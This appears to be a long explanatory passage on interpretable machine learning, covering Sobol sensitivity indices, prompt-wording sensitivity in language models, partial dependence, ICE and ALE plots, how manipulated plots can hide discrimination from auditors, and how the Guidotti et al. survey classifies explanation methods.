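Sobol indices depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose that only 10% of applicants have an existing loan, while income is still evenly split and independent of loan status. For the score, income's first-order index falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the loan's total index rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the model is unchanged. A lender that enters a new market would therefore have to recalculate the indices.

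### Is it all sensitivity analysis?

Guidotti and colleagues list sensitivity analysis as one technique among several, and use it mainly for model inspection. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) instead argue in *Position Paper* that all of interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that its researchers have often reinvented older work without crediting it. The decomposition behind Sobol indices goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, but machine learning researchers now know it better as functional ANOVA. Some of them test a learning algorithm's settings by changing one after another, which they call ablation analysis, although it closely resembles the older one-at-a-time methods.

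Averaged over all applicants, Datta and colleagues' measure is the probability that replacing a feature changes the decision about an applicant. In the loan model, this probability is 0.25 for both income and the loan. For independent features and a yes/no decision, the measure is always twice the numerator of the total Sobol index, so the two methods rank features identically.

Scholbeck and colleagues go further and include LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals and global surrogates, because all of them describe how inputs influence outputs. This grouping seems too broad to be very useful in practice. An analyst can measure the fidelity of a surrogate but not of a Sobol index, and needs to know which they have. However, their historical point and much of their advice about standards are sound.

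One standard is to decide what "important" means before choosing a method. Sensitivity analysts distinguish finding the inputs that matter most (factor prioritization) from finding inputs that can be held constant with little effect (factor fixing). A lender that wants to drop a question from its application form is doing factor fixing and should use the total index. If it relied on the first-order index, which is zero for existing loans, it would wrongly conclude that it could stop asking about them. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that the method tends to define importance in machine learning, so scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

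They also recommend screening many inputs with a method that needs little computation before running one that needs more. The Morris method, from 1991, screens inputs by following several paths through the input space and changing one input at each step, so it doesn't depend on a single baseline. They recommend sensitivity auditing too, in which analysts report what the model is for, what they assumed, how others can reproduce the result and how the people affected see the matter. Analysts can also apply sensitivity analysis to an explanation. The earlier table is a small example, showing that the LIME coefficients for Ana changed with the width of the neighbourhood.

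Applying the older methods to machine learning models raises problems. Sensitivity analysts often study simulations of physical processes, which they can reasonably query with any combination of inputs. A machine learning model is usually trained on correlated features, with little or no data for many combinations. If no applicant in the lender's files had both a high income and a loan, the score of 0.8 would describe a kind of applicant the lender had never had, but it would still account for half of the variance calculated above. Correlation also makes the variance harder to divide among the features. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest measuring some kinds of change only where the training data are dense. That suits an analyst studying real applicants, but an auditor looking for odd behaviour may want to query the unusual combinations as well.

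### Images

A single pixel in an image rarely matters, and there are too many pixels to test. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel et al., 2021) therefore applies Sobol indices to regions of the image. Each input to the analysis is how much of one region is visible. The method hides random combinations of regions, records the network's score for a label each time, and calculates how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for.

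A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so with 32 starting points the formula above gives about 1.6 million queries. Dividing the photograph into an eight-by-eight grid of regions reduces this to 2,112.

Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, the total index can capture interactions between regions. Suppose a network classifies an image as a bird if either the beak or the feet are visible. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the classification. The total index is still above zero for both, because many of the random combinations hide one of them, and the classification then depends on whether the other is visible.

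A Sobol index cannot be negative, so on its own it does not show whether a region counts for or against the label. The network may also react to the gaps themselves, as in the deletion tests described earlier.

### Prompts

People can test a language model in the same way, by varying the wording or layout of a prompt without changing the question. They might rephrase an instruction, reorder the options in a multiple-choice question or label them with numbers instead of letters. If the answer changes, the model is responding to something that should not matter.

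The choice of output matters as much here as it did for the loan model. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts, but answers only 40 questions correctly with both. Then 60 answers switched between right and wrong, and someone who compared only the two accuracies would miss all of them.

Chance can also make a model look sensitive to wording when it is not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If a model with a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right took the test ten times with an identical prompt, its best and worst scores would differ by about 14 percentage points on average. A 14-point gap across ten different wordings would therefore be no evidence that wording matters. Repeating each prompt several times shows how much variation to expect from chance. It also helps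 to report the variance between prompts, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow as prompts are added.

Testers also have to distinguish the model's errors from those of the program that marks its answers. If the program accepts only a single letter, and a new layout leads the model to write out the correct option in full, measured accuracy falls although the model's knowledge has not changed. A simple check is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

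When repeated trials rule out chance and the answers are scored correctly, a difference in results between two prompts is good evidence that the wording affected the model's answers, but it does not show how the model processed the words. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because there is no natural list of all the ways to ask a question, and an untested wording may still change the answer. Stability alone is also not a sign of quality, since a model that answers "B" to every question is completely insensitive to wording.

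## Inspecting a model by partial dependence

The measures in the previous section mostly reduce a feature's influence to a single number. A partial dependence plot instead uses a curve to show the model's average output at each value of the feature. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced these plots in 2001, and they now have a place in regulation. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) report in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that, under guidelines for American insurance regulators, insurers who set prices with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of how each feature relates to the prediction.

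### How to draw the curve

For a model with output $f$, the partial dependence on feature $j$ at the value $x$ is

$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ for their values in the $i$-th of $n$ cases. To estimate it:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as incomes from £10,000 to £100,000.
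2. Give every case in the data the first of these values and leave its other features alone.
3. Query the model on all the altered cases and average the outputs.
4. Do the same for every other value on the grid.
5. Plot the averages against the values and join the points.

In the loan model, where the four kinds of applicant are equally common, these are the same averages that the first-order Sobol indices use, so the plot for income rises from 0.35 to 0.65. If we give everybody a loan, half score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The two effects cancel, so the plot for the loan stays flat at 0.5.

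Averaging does no such harm in an additive model, where the partial dependence plot has the same shape as the feature's own term and can differ from it only in height.

### Individual curves

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one curve for each case, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

$$\text{ICE}_j^{(i)}(x) = f\big(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

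The partial dependence curve is the average of the curves for individual applicants. In the loan example, the curves of low-income applicants fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and those of high-income applicants rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which shows that the feature interacts with income. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all its curves are parallel. To make differences in shape easier to see, an analyst can shift the curves so that they all start at zero.

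Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression, who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They trained a model to predict how depressed each patient would be after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for the treatment was flat, but the curves for individual patients crossed. Switching a patient from therapy to paroxetine changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost a fifth of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried ones with paroxetine.

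With so few patients and 37 other features, the model might have learned this pattern from noise. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. Somebody guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The researchers found it easy to identify, but they had already seen it, and it would have been a stricter test to ask someone who had not.

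*VINE* (2019), a paper on visualizing interactions, points out that when a plot has thousands of individual curves, they overlap so much that interesting ones disappear. Plotting a random sample of the curves helps, but it may leave out a small group whose curves differ from the rest.

The average can also hide violations of a rule such as "a higher income never lowers the score", because it can rise while the curves for some applicants fall. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, recommends partial dependence plots for checking such rules, but the check needs the individual curves as well.

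### Averages over cases that never occur

Goldstein and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted score rose with pH. For many low-alcohol wines, it fell at first and rose only at high pH, where the data contained no low-alcohol wines. The network had probably extended the trend from stronger wines. A partial dependence plot averages predictions made where there are no data with the rest.

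The loan model shows how much that can matter. Suppose that applicants with a low income and an existing loan never occur, and that the other three kinds are equally common. Two thirds of applicants now have a high income. If we give everybody a loan, a third score 0.2 and two thirds score 0.8, so the plot for the loan rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But the 0.2 is the score of somebody who doesn't exist, and the lender could change it without affecting a single applicant. Here is what would happen to both plots:

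| Score for low income with a loan | Plot for the loan (no → yes) | Plot for income (low → high) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.6 |
| 0.2 (the actual model) | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.6 |

A higher income seems to help, make no difference or hurt, depending on this one score. Each plot correctly describes its model, but the training data contain no evidence about this case, so the model's score for it may be arbitrary.

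If outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\lambda$ of the queries at some value fall outside the data, then the model's behaviour on realistic cases determines the plot there only to within a band of width $\lambda$. In the table, $\lambda$ is one third at the right-hand end of the loan plot, so that end can lie anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87. Reporting $\lambda$ along the curve would show readers which parts to trust, though with many features, deciding which cases count as outside the data takes judgement.

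Apley (2016) tested partial dependence on simulated data in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The data had two closely correlated features, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. Apley generated 50 datasets of 200 cases and trained a small neural network on each. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with an $R^2$ of around 0.97, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too far from the true effects to be useful. High accuracy doesn't prevent this error, because the test cases come from the same narrow region as the training cases, while the plot also uses the model's output outside that region.

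A model's behavior outside that region depends on its type, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In a random forest, each tree's prediction for an empty region is the average outcome of training cases from one of the region's edges, and different trees use different edges. When Hooker and Mentch made an outcome depend on only one feature, the forest's curves outside the data made a second, correlated feature appear to matter too. Neural networks varied more from one training run to the next. A linear model fitted to linear data had neither problem, because it extrapolates correctly.

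The same mechanism distorts permutation importance, a popular measure of how much accuracy a model loses when an analyst shuffles one feature. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy would query the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In a simulation with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger.

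### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid unrealistic cases is to average only over cases whose actual value of the feature is close to $x$. Apley calls the result a marginal plot. With the three remaining kinds of applicant, the marginal plot for income rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Every applicant in it is real, but income does not cause the rise. Among applicants without a loan, both income groups score 0.5. The high-income group has a higher average because half of its members have a loan. A marginal plot therefore mixes the effect of a feature with the effects of whatever is correlated with it.

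Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the output rather than the output:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end of that interval, leaving its other features alone.
3. Average the differences within the interval.
4. To get the curve's height at $x$, add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains $x$.
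5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the shift, the formula is

$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \Big[f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$.

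No case moves further than the width of its own interval, so the queries stay close to the data. Subtracting two outputs for the same case removes the effect of the other features. If the model has learned $x_1 + x_2^2$, the difference is $(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$, and the curve for $x_1$ is correctly a straight line. The marginal plot would show roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$, because $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$. In all 50 of Apley's datasets, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

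| Curve | What it averages at $x$ | Over which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | The output | All cases, whatever their own value |
| Individual curve | Nothing | One case |
| Marginal plot | The output | Cases whose own value is near $x$ |
| Accumulated local effects | Changes in the output, interval by interval | The cases in each interval up to $x$ |

ALE also needs far fewer queries than partial dependence. It uses two per case, while partial dependence uses one per case at every grid point. With 10,000 applicants and 50 grid points, ALE needs 20,000 queries and partial dependence needs 500,000.

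The main drawback is that the curve is harder to interpret. Its first steps come from the poorest applicants and its last steps from the richest, so the total rise may not match how the model's output would change for any one applicant whose income rose across the whole range. The analyst also has to choose the intervals. According to the ICO's guidance, very narrow intervals make the estimates unstable and very wide ones hide the model's complexity. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses 20 intervals for each feature in its ALE plots of effects on patients' risk over time.

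Accumulated local effects (ALE) don't help much with yes/no features, because there are no small steps between "no" and "yes". To measure the effect of income in the loan model, ALE has to compare an applicant who has a high income and a loan with the same applicant on a low income, but no applicant with a low income has a loan.

Strong interactions cause a different difficulty. For the model $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features are normally distributed around zero with correlation $\rho$, the partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is a parabola proportional to $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. Apley thinks it is unclear which curve is more meaningful, since nobody should interpret either feature's curve without looking at the interaction. Some statisticians still prefer partial dependence. Xin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Grömping which argues that partial dependence is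 conceptually sounder than ALE.

### Plots that hide discrimination

Because partial dependence plots rely on unrealistic cases, a company could manipulate them to hide a variable's effect. Xin and colleagues showed this using almost 100,000 French car insurance policies and the records of nearly 6,000 offenders in Florida. They built models that gave nearly all real people the same predictions as the original models but had almost flat plots. They hid the effects of the driver's age and the car's value in the insurance data, and the effects of age and race in the Florida data.

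A model can be altered to produce misleading partial dependence plots even when its features are not strongly correlated. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions on average, but its plots made an important feature look almost irrelevant and an irrelevant one look important.

Xin and colleagues found that drawing all the individual curves exposed the manipulation in the Florida data, because some had very strange shapes. Drawing only the 10th and 90th percentiles was much less effective, and they warn that a more careful attacker might make the individual curves look normal too. They also suggest asking the company for the correlations between features, and fitting an additive model to the outputs to see whether its curves differ from the partial dependence plots. The attack assumes that the regulator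 cannot read the company's code.

The advice against using partial dependence plots as evidence that a model does not discriminate seems right even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor, because a flat plot can hide opposite effects that cancel out in the average. An auditor can learn more by comparing the model's outputs for real members of each group. A company cannot disguise these outputs without changing its decisions, unless it shows the auditor a different model from the one it uses.

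### When a curve shows cause and effect

People who see a partial dependence curve rise with income may conclude that earning more would help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers handing over their plots to decision-makers who want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. The ICO's guidance says that partial dependence plots can allow "deeper causal understandings of the behaviour of an opaque model". That is a fair claim about the model, because changing an input and recording the output is an experiment on it. But the experiment doesn't establish whether a higher income would make somebody more likely to repay.

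Zhao and Hastie (2021) noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that Friedman's formula is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed for estimating causal effects, the back-door adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_j = x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j = x, X_{-j}\big]\Big].$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome, and $do(X_j = x)$ means that somebody sets the feature to $x$ instead of merely observing it. If the model's output is a good estimate of the inner expectation, the right-hand side is the partial dependence. A causal reading then depends on these conditions:

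- The model estimates the outcome well.
- The other features account for everything that influences both feature $j$ and the outcome, and none of them is itself a consequence of feature $j$. (This is a slightly simplified version of Pearl's back-door criterion.)
- Every combination of values that enters the average can occur.

The population with three kinds of applicant violates the last condition. The second condition is usually the hardest to defend, because checking it requires knowing what causes what, not just having the data. Suppose people with steady jobs find it easier both to get loans and to repay them, and the lender doesn't record how steady a job is. Then an existing loan will look more favourable than it is, and taking one out would not help an applicant as much as the curve suggests.

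If a feature affects another of the model's inputs, its partial dependence curve leaves out part of its effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* gives an example in which parents' income affects how well funded a school is, and both affect the starting salaries of its graduates. A partial dependence plot for income holds funding constant, so it misses the effect that comes through funding. The paper proposes a second curve that lets funding change with income, and the two curves can have quite different shapes. Drawing the second curve requires a causal model of how income affects funding, and such a model is often hard to obtain.

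Even a correct causal effect can mislead. For example, asthma may really have lowered the pneumonia patients' risk of dying, but only as long as hospitals kept sending those with asthma to intensive care.

### The remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to mark each individual curve at the case's actual value, as Goldstein and colleagues do, so that readers can see how far the curve extends beyond the data. Hooker and Mentch draw a solid line only over values that are plausible for that case. This requires an estimate of how the feature depends on all the others, which is difficult to get when there are many features. They warn that averaging only the solid parts would bring back the problem with marginal plots.

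They are more favourable to fitting an additive model to the black box's outputs and reading its curves, which is a form of model explanation. This takes extra training, and the additive model can miss interactions. The additive model "0.5, plus 0.3 for an existing loan" has perfect fidelity for the three remaining kinds of applicant and gives income no effect. But it predicts a score of 0.8 for the missing kind, which the loan model scores at 0.2. The additive model is therefore good for describing how the lender treats its current applicants, but bad for predicting what would happen if a new kind appeared.

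To measure a feature's importance, the analyst can remove it and retrain the model. This requires training a new model for each feature, and it makes correlated features look unimportant because each can stand in for the other. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three alternatives, including a restricted version of ALE and a method that replaces features with knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

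Avoiding extrapolation still leaves open how to define a feature's importance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when features are highly correlated, importance scores that ignore the correlations often differ drastically from those that account for them, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. Its own measure is based on ALE.

Analysts usually draw these plots without any indication of uncertainty. Xin and colleagues mention a remedy called bootstrapping, in which the analyst redraws the plot for many random resamples of the data and shows how much the curve varies. This takes little computation if the model stays the same, but it then captures only the averaging error, which is small in a large dataset. Most of the variation between Apley's 50 networks came from training on different data, and the analyst would have to retrain the model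 for every resample to see it. Retraining is easy for a lender's model but impractical for one that took weeks to train.

### Pixels, words and concepts

Partial dependence suits tables because a column has the same meaning in every row. An income column, for example, records the same quantity for every applicant. Its values have a natural order, and changing an applicant's income still leaves a recognizable applicant. *VINE* covers only tables because what counts as a feature is so different in images and text.

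Partial dependence is hard to apply to individual pixels and words. An analyst could draw the curve for the pixel in row 100 and column 100 by setting its brightness to each value in every image and averaging the outputs. But that pixel may belong to a beak in one image and to the sky in the next. Brightening it might raise the score for "bird" in some images and lower it in others, so the curve would be nearly flat. With text, making "bank" the third word of every text in a collection would turn most of them into nonsense, and the possible words have no order along which to draw a curve.

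A more promising approach is to vary a feature that people have a name for, such as the shape of a bird's wing. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* argues that such features are more useful than pixels to anyone who wants to change how a model behaves. They are also harder to analyze. An analyst can experiment by changing a pixel, but a concept is not an input to the model, so comparing images with and without it is only observational. If most birds with webbed feet are on water, a network that responds to the water will seem to respond to the feet. The paper criticizes existing causal methods for assuming that no such hidden influences exist.

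A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this difficulty because its second stage takes concepts as inputs. For the arthritis model described earlier, an analyst can vary the estimate for bone spurs and plot the predicted severity, just as with tabular data. However, the curve describes only the second stage, and when concepts tend to occur together, varying one while holding the others fixed will again produce combinations that no doctor has seen in a knee.

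## Whether inspection is a separate kind of problem

Partial dependence plots and sensitivity indices describe a whole model without copying it. Guidotti and colleagues use this difference to separate inspection from model explanation, which requires an interpretable global predictor. One can check whether a method's result returns an answer for a new case, as a surrogate tree does and a ranking of features doesn't.

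Guidotti and colleagues blur this test by placing inspection "somehow in the middle" between model and outcome explanation, depending on the motivation of each paper. In different passages, they also say its aim is to represent some property of the model, to show how the model behaves internally, or to show why the model returns some predictions more often than others. A partial dependence plot fits the first description but not the second, because the analyst draws it by querying the model from outside.

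### Methods that fit in two places

The published survey lists 20 inspection methods, but at least one of them, TreeView, solves the model explanation problem. TreeView divides a deep network's feature space into groups, trains a random forest to predict which group a case belongs to, and shows a single decision tree as an approximation of the network. That tree is an interpretable global predictor, which is what solving the model explanation problem requires.

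FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure) has the opposite fault. Guidotti and colleagues list it under model explanation, but it returns only a score for each feature. It takes the model's average output at each value of the feature and measures how much those averages vary. For the loan model, the averages for income are 0.35 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For the existing loan, both averages are 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero. Squaring the standard deviations and dividing by the variance of the model's output, 0.045, gives 0.5 and 0, which are the first-order Sobol indices from the section on sensitivity analysis. FIRM therefore makes the same measurement as a method that counts as inspection.

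Methods that look for interactions between features are split in the same way. GoldenEye finds groups of features that jointly affect a model's predictive power, and the variable interaction network shows how important the interactions are. Neither returns a predictor, but GoldenEye appears under model explanation and the variable interaction network under inspection.

The border between inspection and outcome explanation is even less clear. Guidotti and colleagues say that some papers in their section on explaining single outputs of deep networks could equally stand in the section on inspection, and vice versa. Two methods appear in both tables:

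- A 2017 method by Zintgraf and colleagues produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that count for or against an output. It can produce the same kind of map for any node inside the network, and for this reason Guidotti and colleagues also count it as inspection.
- VisualBackProp, from 2016, shows which pixels contribute most to a prediction. Its developers built it to debug networks that steer self-driving cars. Guidotti and colleagues call it a valuable inspection tool because engineers can easily use it during both training and operation.

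There is good reason to list the method by Zintgraf and colleagues twice, since an output and an internal node are different things to explain. The reason given for VisualBackProp, that it is useful for debugging, is weaker because it would make LIME an inspection method too. LIME helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow to recognize wolves.

The survey lists integrated gradients only under inspection, although the method explains one output at a time. An earlier method based on Shapley values, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko published in 2010, is listed under outcome explanation. Yet the two methods can explain a prediction in the same way. When we compared Ana with an applicant who has a low income and no loan, integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave 0.3 to her income and 0 to her loan.

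These cases are awkward because the definition of outcome explanation requires an interpretable local predictor, and many methods for explaining single outputs don't produce one. Guidotti and colleagues treat a heatmap as the local predictor. Of the 22 methods in their table for outcome explanation, 12 return a map of this kind. Some researchers do intend such a map to support predictions, including Fong and Vedaldi, who regard an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs. But an ordinary heatmap can't be used to label a new photograph.

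If a heatmap counts as a predictor, a partial dependence curve should too. The curve for income gives 0.35 for a low income and 0.65 for a high one. Someone who used these numbers to predict applicants' scores would make exactly the same predictions as the best linear surrogate of the loan model. Whether the curve is an inspection result or a model explanation therefore depends on whether we read it as a pair of averages or use it to predict.

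Shapley values are ambiguous too. Lundberg and Lee write them as a linear formula in which each feature adds its value if it is present. For Ana and the reference applicant above, the formula is 0.5 plus 0.3 for a high income. It gives the right score for both of them, but it predicts 0.8 instead of 0.5 for an applicant with a high income and no loan, and 0.5 instead of 0.2 for one with a low income and a loan. The formula is therefore a poor local surrogate, but most people who use Shapley values want to divide up one prediction and never use the formula to make another.

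The survey's three black-box problems combine two distinctions: whether the result concerns all inputs or just one, and whether it predicts the model's output for other cases. These distinctions give four possible combinations.

| | Predicts outputs for other cases | Describes the model without predicting |
|---|---|---|
| **All inputs** | Model explanation: Trepan, TreeView | Inspection: partial dependence, Sobol indices, FIRM |
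| **One input** | Outcome explanation: LIME, LORE | No name of its own: integrated gradients, most heatmaps, individual curves, counterfactuals |

Most of the disputed methods are in the bottom right cell. The definition of inspection, read literally, covers this cell, because a set of instances can contain just one. But then most heatmaps would have to move from outcome explanation to inspection, and someone who wanted to know why a network labelled a photograph "wolf" would have to look for them there.

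### What changed between the preprint and the published version

The preprint of the survey contains neither the test nor the remark about the middle. It also defines the inspection problem in terms of the model's behaviour, which the later definition replaces with one of the model's properties. A drawing of a surrogate tree is a visual representation of a model's behaviour, so under the old definition nearly every solution to the model explanation problem would also have solved the inspection problem. The preprint included TreeView in its inspection list, which the old definition allowed, and TreeView stayed on the list after the definition changed.

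The list grew from 13 methods to 20. One addition was work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who reconstruct an image from a network's internal encoding of it to see how much information the encoding retains. They found that several layers keep photographically accurate information. In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues put this work under transparent design because the reconstructed images resemble prototypes. In the published version, they list it under inspection in the tables but also still discuss it in the section on transparent design. They also moved the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko from transparent design to outcome explanation.

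Both moves were corrections, because each of these methods explains a model that already exists, so neither is transparent design. Guidotti and colleagues missed a similar case. Both versions put additive models, including those from the pneumonia study, under model explanation, although Caruana and colleagues trained those models on patient records, not on another model's outputs. Still, anyone who knows how the models were trained can easily tell which category they belong in.

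The published survey did not settle how to separate inspection from outcome explanation. It kept integrated gradients in the same category and added the two heatmap methods to both categories. Knowing more about how these methods work would not resolve the disagreement, which is about which of their features should determine the category.

### One formula behind several methods

There is also a mathematical reason why the categories overlap. Let $i$ be +1 for a high income and −1 for a low one, and let $l$ be +1 for an existing loan and −1 for none. The loan model's score is then

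$$f(i, l) = 0.5 + 0.15\,i + 0.15\,i\,l.$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the separate effect of income, and the third is the joint effect of income and the loan. The loan has no separate effect, so it has no term of its own. For Ana, both $i$ and $l$ are +1 and the terms add up to 0.8. For Ben, $i$ is −1 and $l$ is +1, which gives 0.2.

Any model has a similar decomposition:

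$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ depends on one feature, each $f_{jk}$ on two, and so on up to a term that depends on all the features. We need a constraint to make the terms unique. If the features are independent, the usual constraint is that every term except $f_0$ must average to zero over each of its features.

Many explanation methods keep some of these terms and discard or combine the others:

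| Result | What it keeps | Value in the loan model | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on income | Constant and income term | $0.5 + 0.15i$ | Inspection |
| First-order sensitivity index for income | Variance of the income term, as a share of the total | 0.5 | Inspection |
| FIRM score for income | Standard deviation of the income term | 0.15 | Model explanation |
| Shapley value for income | Income term and half of the joint term | $0.15i + 0.075il$ | Outcome explanation |
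| Linear surrogate | Constant and separate terms | $0.5 + 0.15i$ | Model explanation |
| Additive surrogate with a pairwise term | Everything | $0.5 + 0.15i + 0.15il$ | Model explanation |

For Ana, the Shapley value for income is 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225, and the loan's is 0.075, the other half of the joint term. We found the same values earlier by averaging over the orders in which we could learn her features.

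Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, showed that this works in general. They define the terms so that a feature's partial dependence is the constant plus the feature's own term. The feature's Shapley value is its own term, plus half of every two-feature term that includes it, a third of every such three-feature term, and so on. This holds for Shapley values computed by filling in unknown features without regard to correlations. The exact calculation is feasible only if each of the model's terms involves few features, because a model with thirty features can have more than a billion terms.

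Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) connect the same methods from the other direction in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They define a series of explanations called $n$-Shapley values, which can include joint terms for up to $n$ features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case $n = 1$. When $n$ equals the number of features, the explanation is the full decomposition at that input. For Ana, moving from $n = 1$ to $n = 2$ replaces "income 0.225, loan 0.075" with "income 0.15, loan 0, both together 0.15". They also prove that ordinary Shapley values recover the terms of any model without interactions, so explaining enough individual predictions is another way to draw such a model's curves.

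Even when features interact, local results can be averaged into a global one. Among applicants with a high income, the Shapley value for income is 0.225 for those with a loan and 0.075 for those without. The average is 0.15, which is the height of the partial dependence curve above 0.5 at a high income. An analyst could therefore draw the curve by averaging outcome explanations, at least when the features are independent, as they are here.

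These methods don't all solve the same problem, because most of them discard information that others keep. For example, the models $0.5 + 0.15i + c\,il$ have identical partial dependence plots for both features, whatever the value of $c$. But if $c$ is 0.15, the lender refuses only low-income applicants with a loan. If $c$ is 0, it refuses everyone with a low income, and if $c$ is −0.15, it refuses only low-income applicants without a loan. No one could tell from the plots which policy the lender follows.

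Similarly, Ana's Shapley values don't determine what she would score without her loan. They would be the same if the model were $0.5 + 0.225i + 0.075l$, which has no interaction. In that model, Ana would score 0.65 without her loan, while in the lender's model she would score 0.5. This score can be computed from an exact surrogate but not from a single set of Shapley values, even though both come from the same decomposition.

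### Three ways to sort the methods

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith compares how researchers classify explanation methods. Some sort them by how they work, for example by whether they change the inputs and observe the output. Others sort them by the form of the result, such as a list of important features or a surrogate model. Others use conceptual distinctions, such as global versus local, and some mix these approaches. Partial dependence would be grouped with Shapley values under the first approach, because both change the inputs, but separated from them under the other two. Speith argues that a single approach may not be enough, and suggests merging them, building a database of methods, or giving users a decision tree to help them choose.

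For inspection, this leaves three main options.

Inspection is worth treating as a separate kind of problem, mainly because readers check its results differently from a surrogate. A surrogate is meant to match the black box on every case it covers, so one can test it on fresh cases and report its fidelity. A partial dependence plot shows an average, so readers have to check whether it includes unrealistic cases or hides effects that cancel out. Some questions also don't need a surrogate. To show that a higher income can lower the score, an auditor only has to find one applicant for whom it does, and a surrogate with 99% fidelity could miss that applicant.

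The weakness of this option is that the category's members share little except the lack of a predictor, so a reader can infer very little about what a method returns from its being an inspection method. Of the survey's 20 inspection methods, ten use sensitivity analysis or partial dependence to study how outputs depend on inputs. Seven study what activates the parts of neural networks, two produce heatmaps, and the last is TreeView.

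One option is to fold inspection into global and local explanation. Bodria and colleagues, who include three of the survey's six authors, did roughly this in 2021. They label methods using only three distinctions: transparent by design or post hoc, global or local, and applicable to any model or only to one type. Partial dependence would be post hoc, global and applicable to any model. This avoids arguments about the middle category, and a method can have two labels if necessary, as SHAP does when they mark it as both global and local.

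But their definition of a global explanation, as one that is complete and valid for any instance, doesn't fit partial dependence well. The flat plot for existing loans is neither, because a loan changes every applicant's score by 0.3. The definition in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) has the same problem, since it says global explanations explain a model and its logic as a whole. "Global" can mean that a result takes all inputs into account, or that it covers everything the model does with them. A partial dependence plot is global only in the first sense, so a taxonomy that uses one label for both senses puts it in the same category as a surrogate.

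Another distinction from Schwalbe and Finzel comes closer. They call making a model's properties inspectable "explicability", and reserve "explainability" for the further step of making the model, its context or the evidence for its decisions understandable to people. Inspection would then be a step towards explanation. This fits an engineer who notices an odd curve and investigates its cause, but an auditor who has found the applicant whose score falls as income rises may have no further question.

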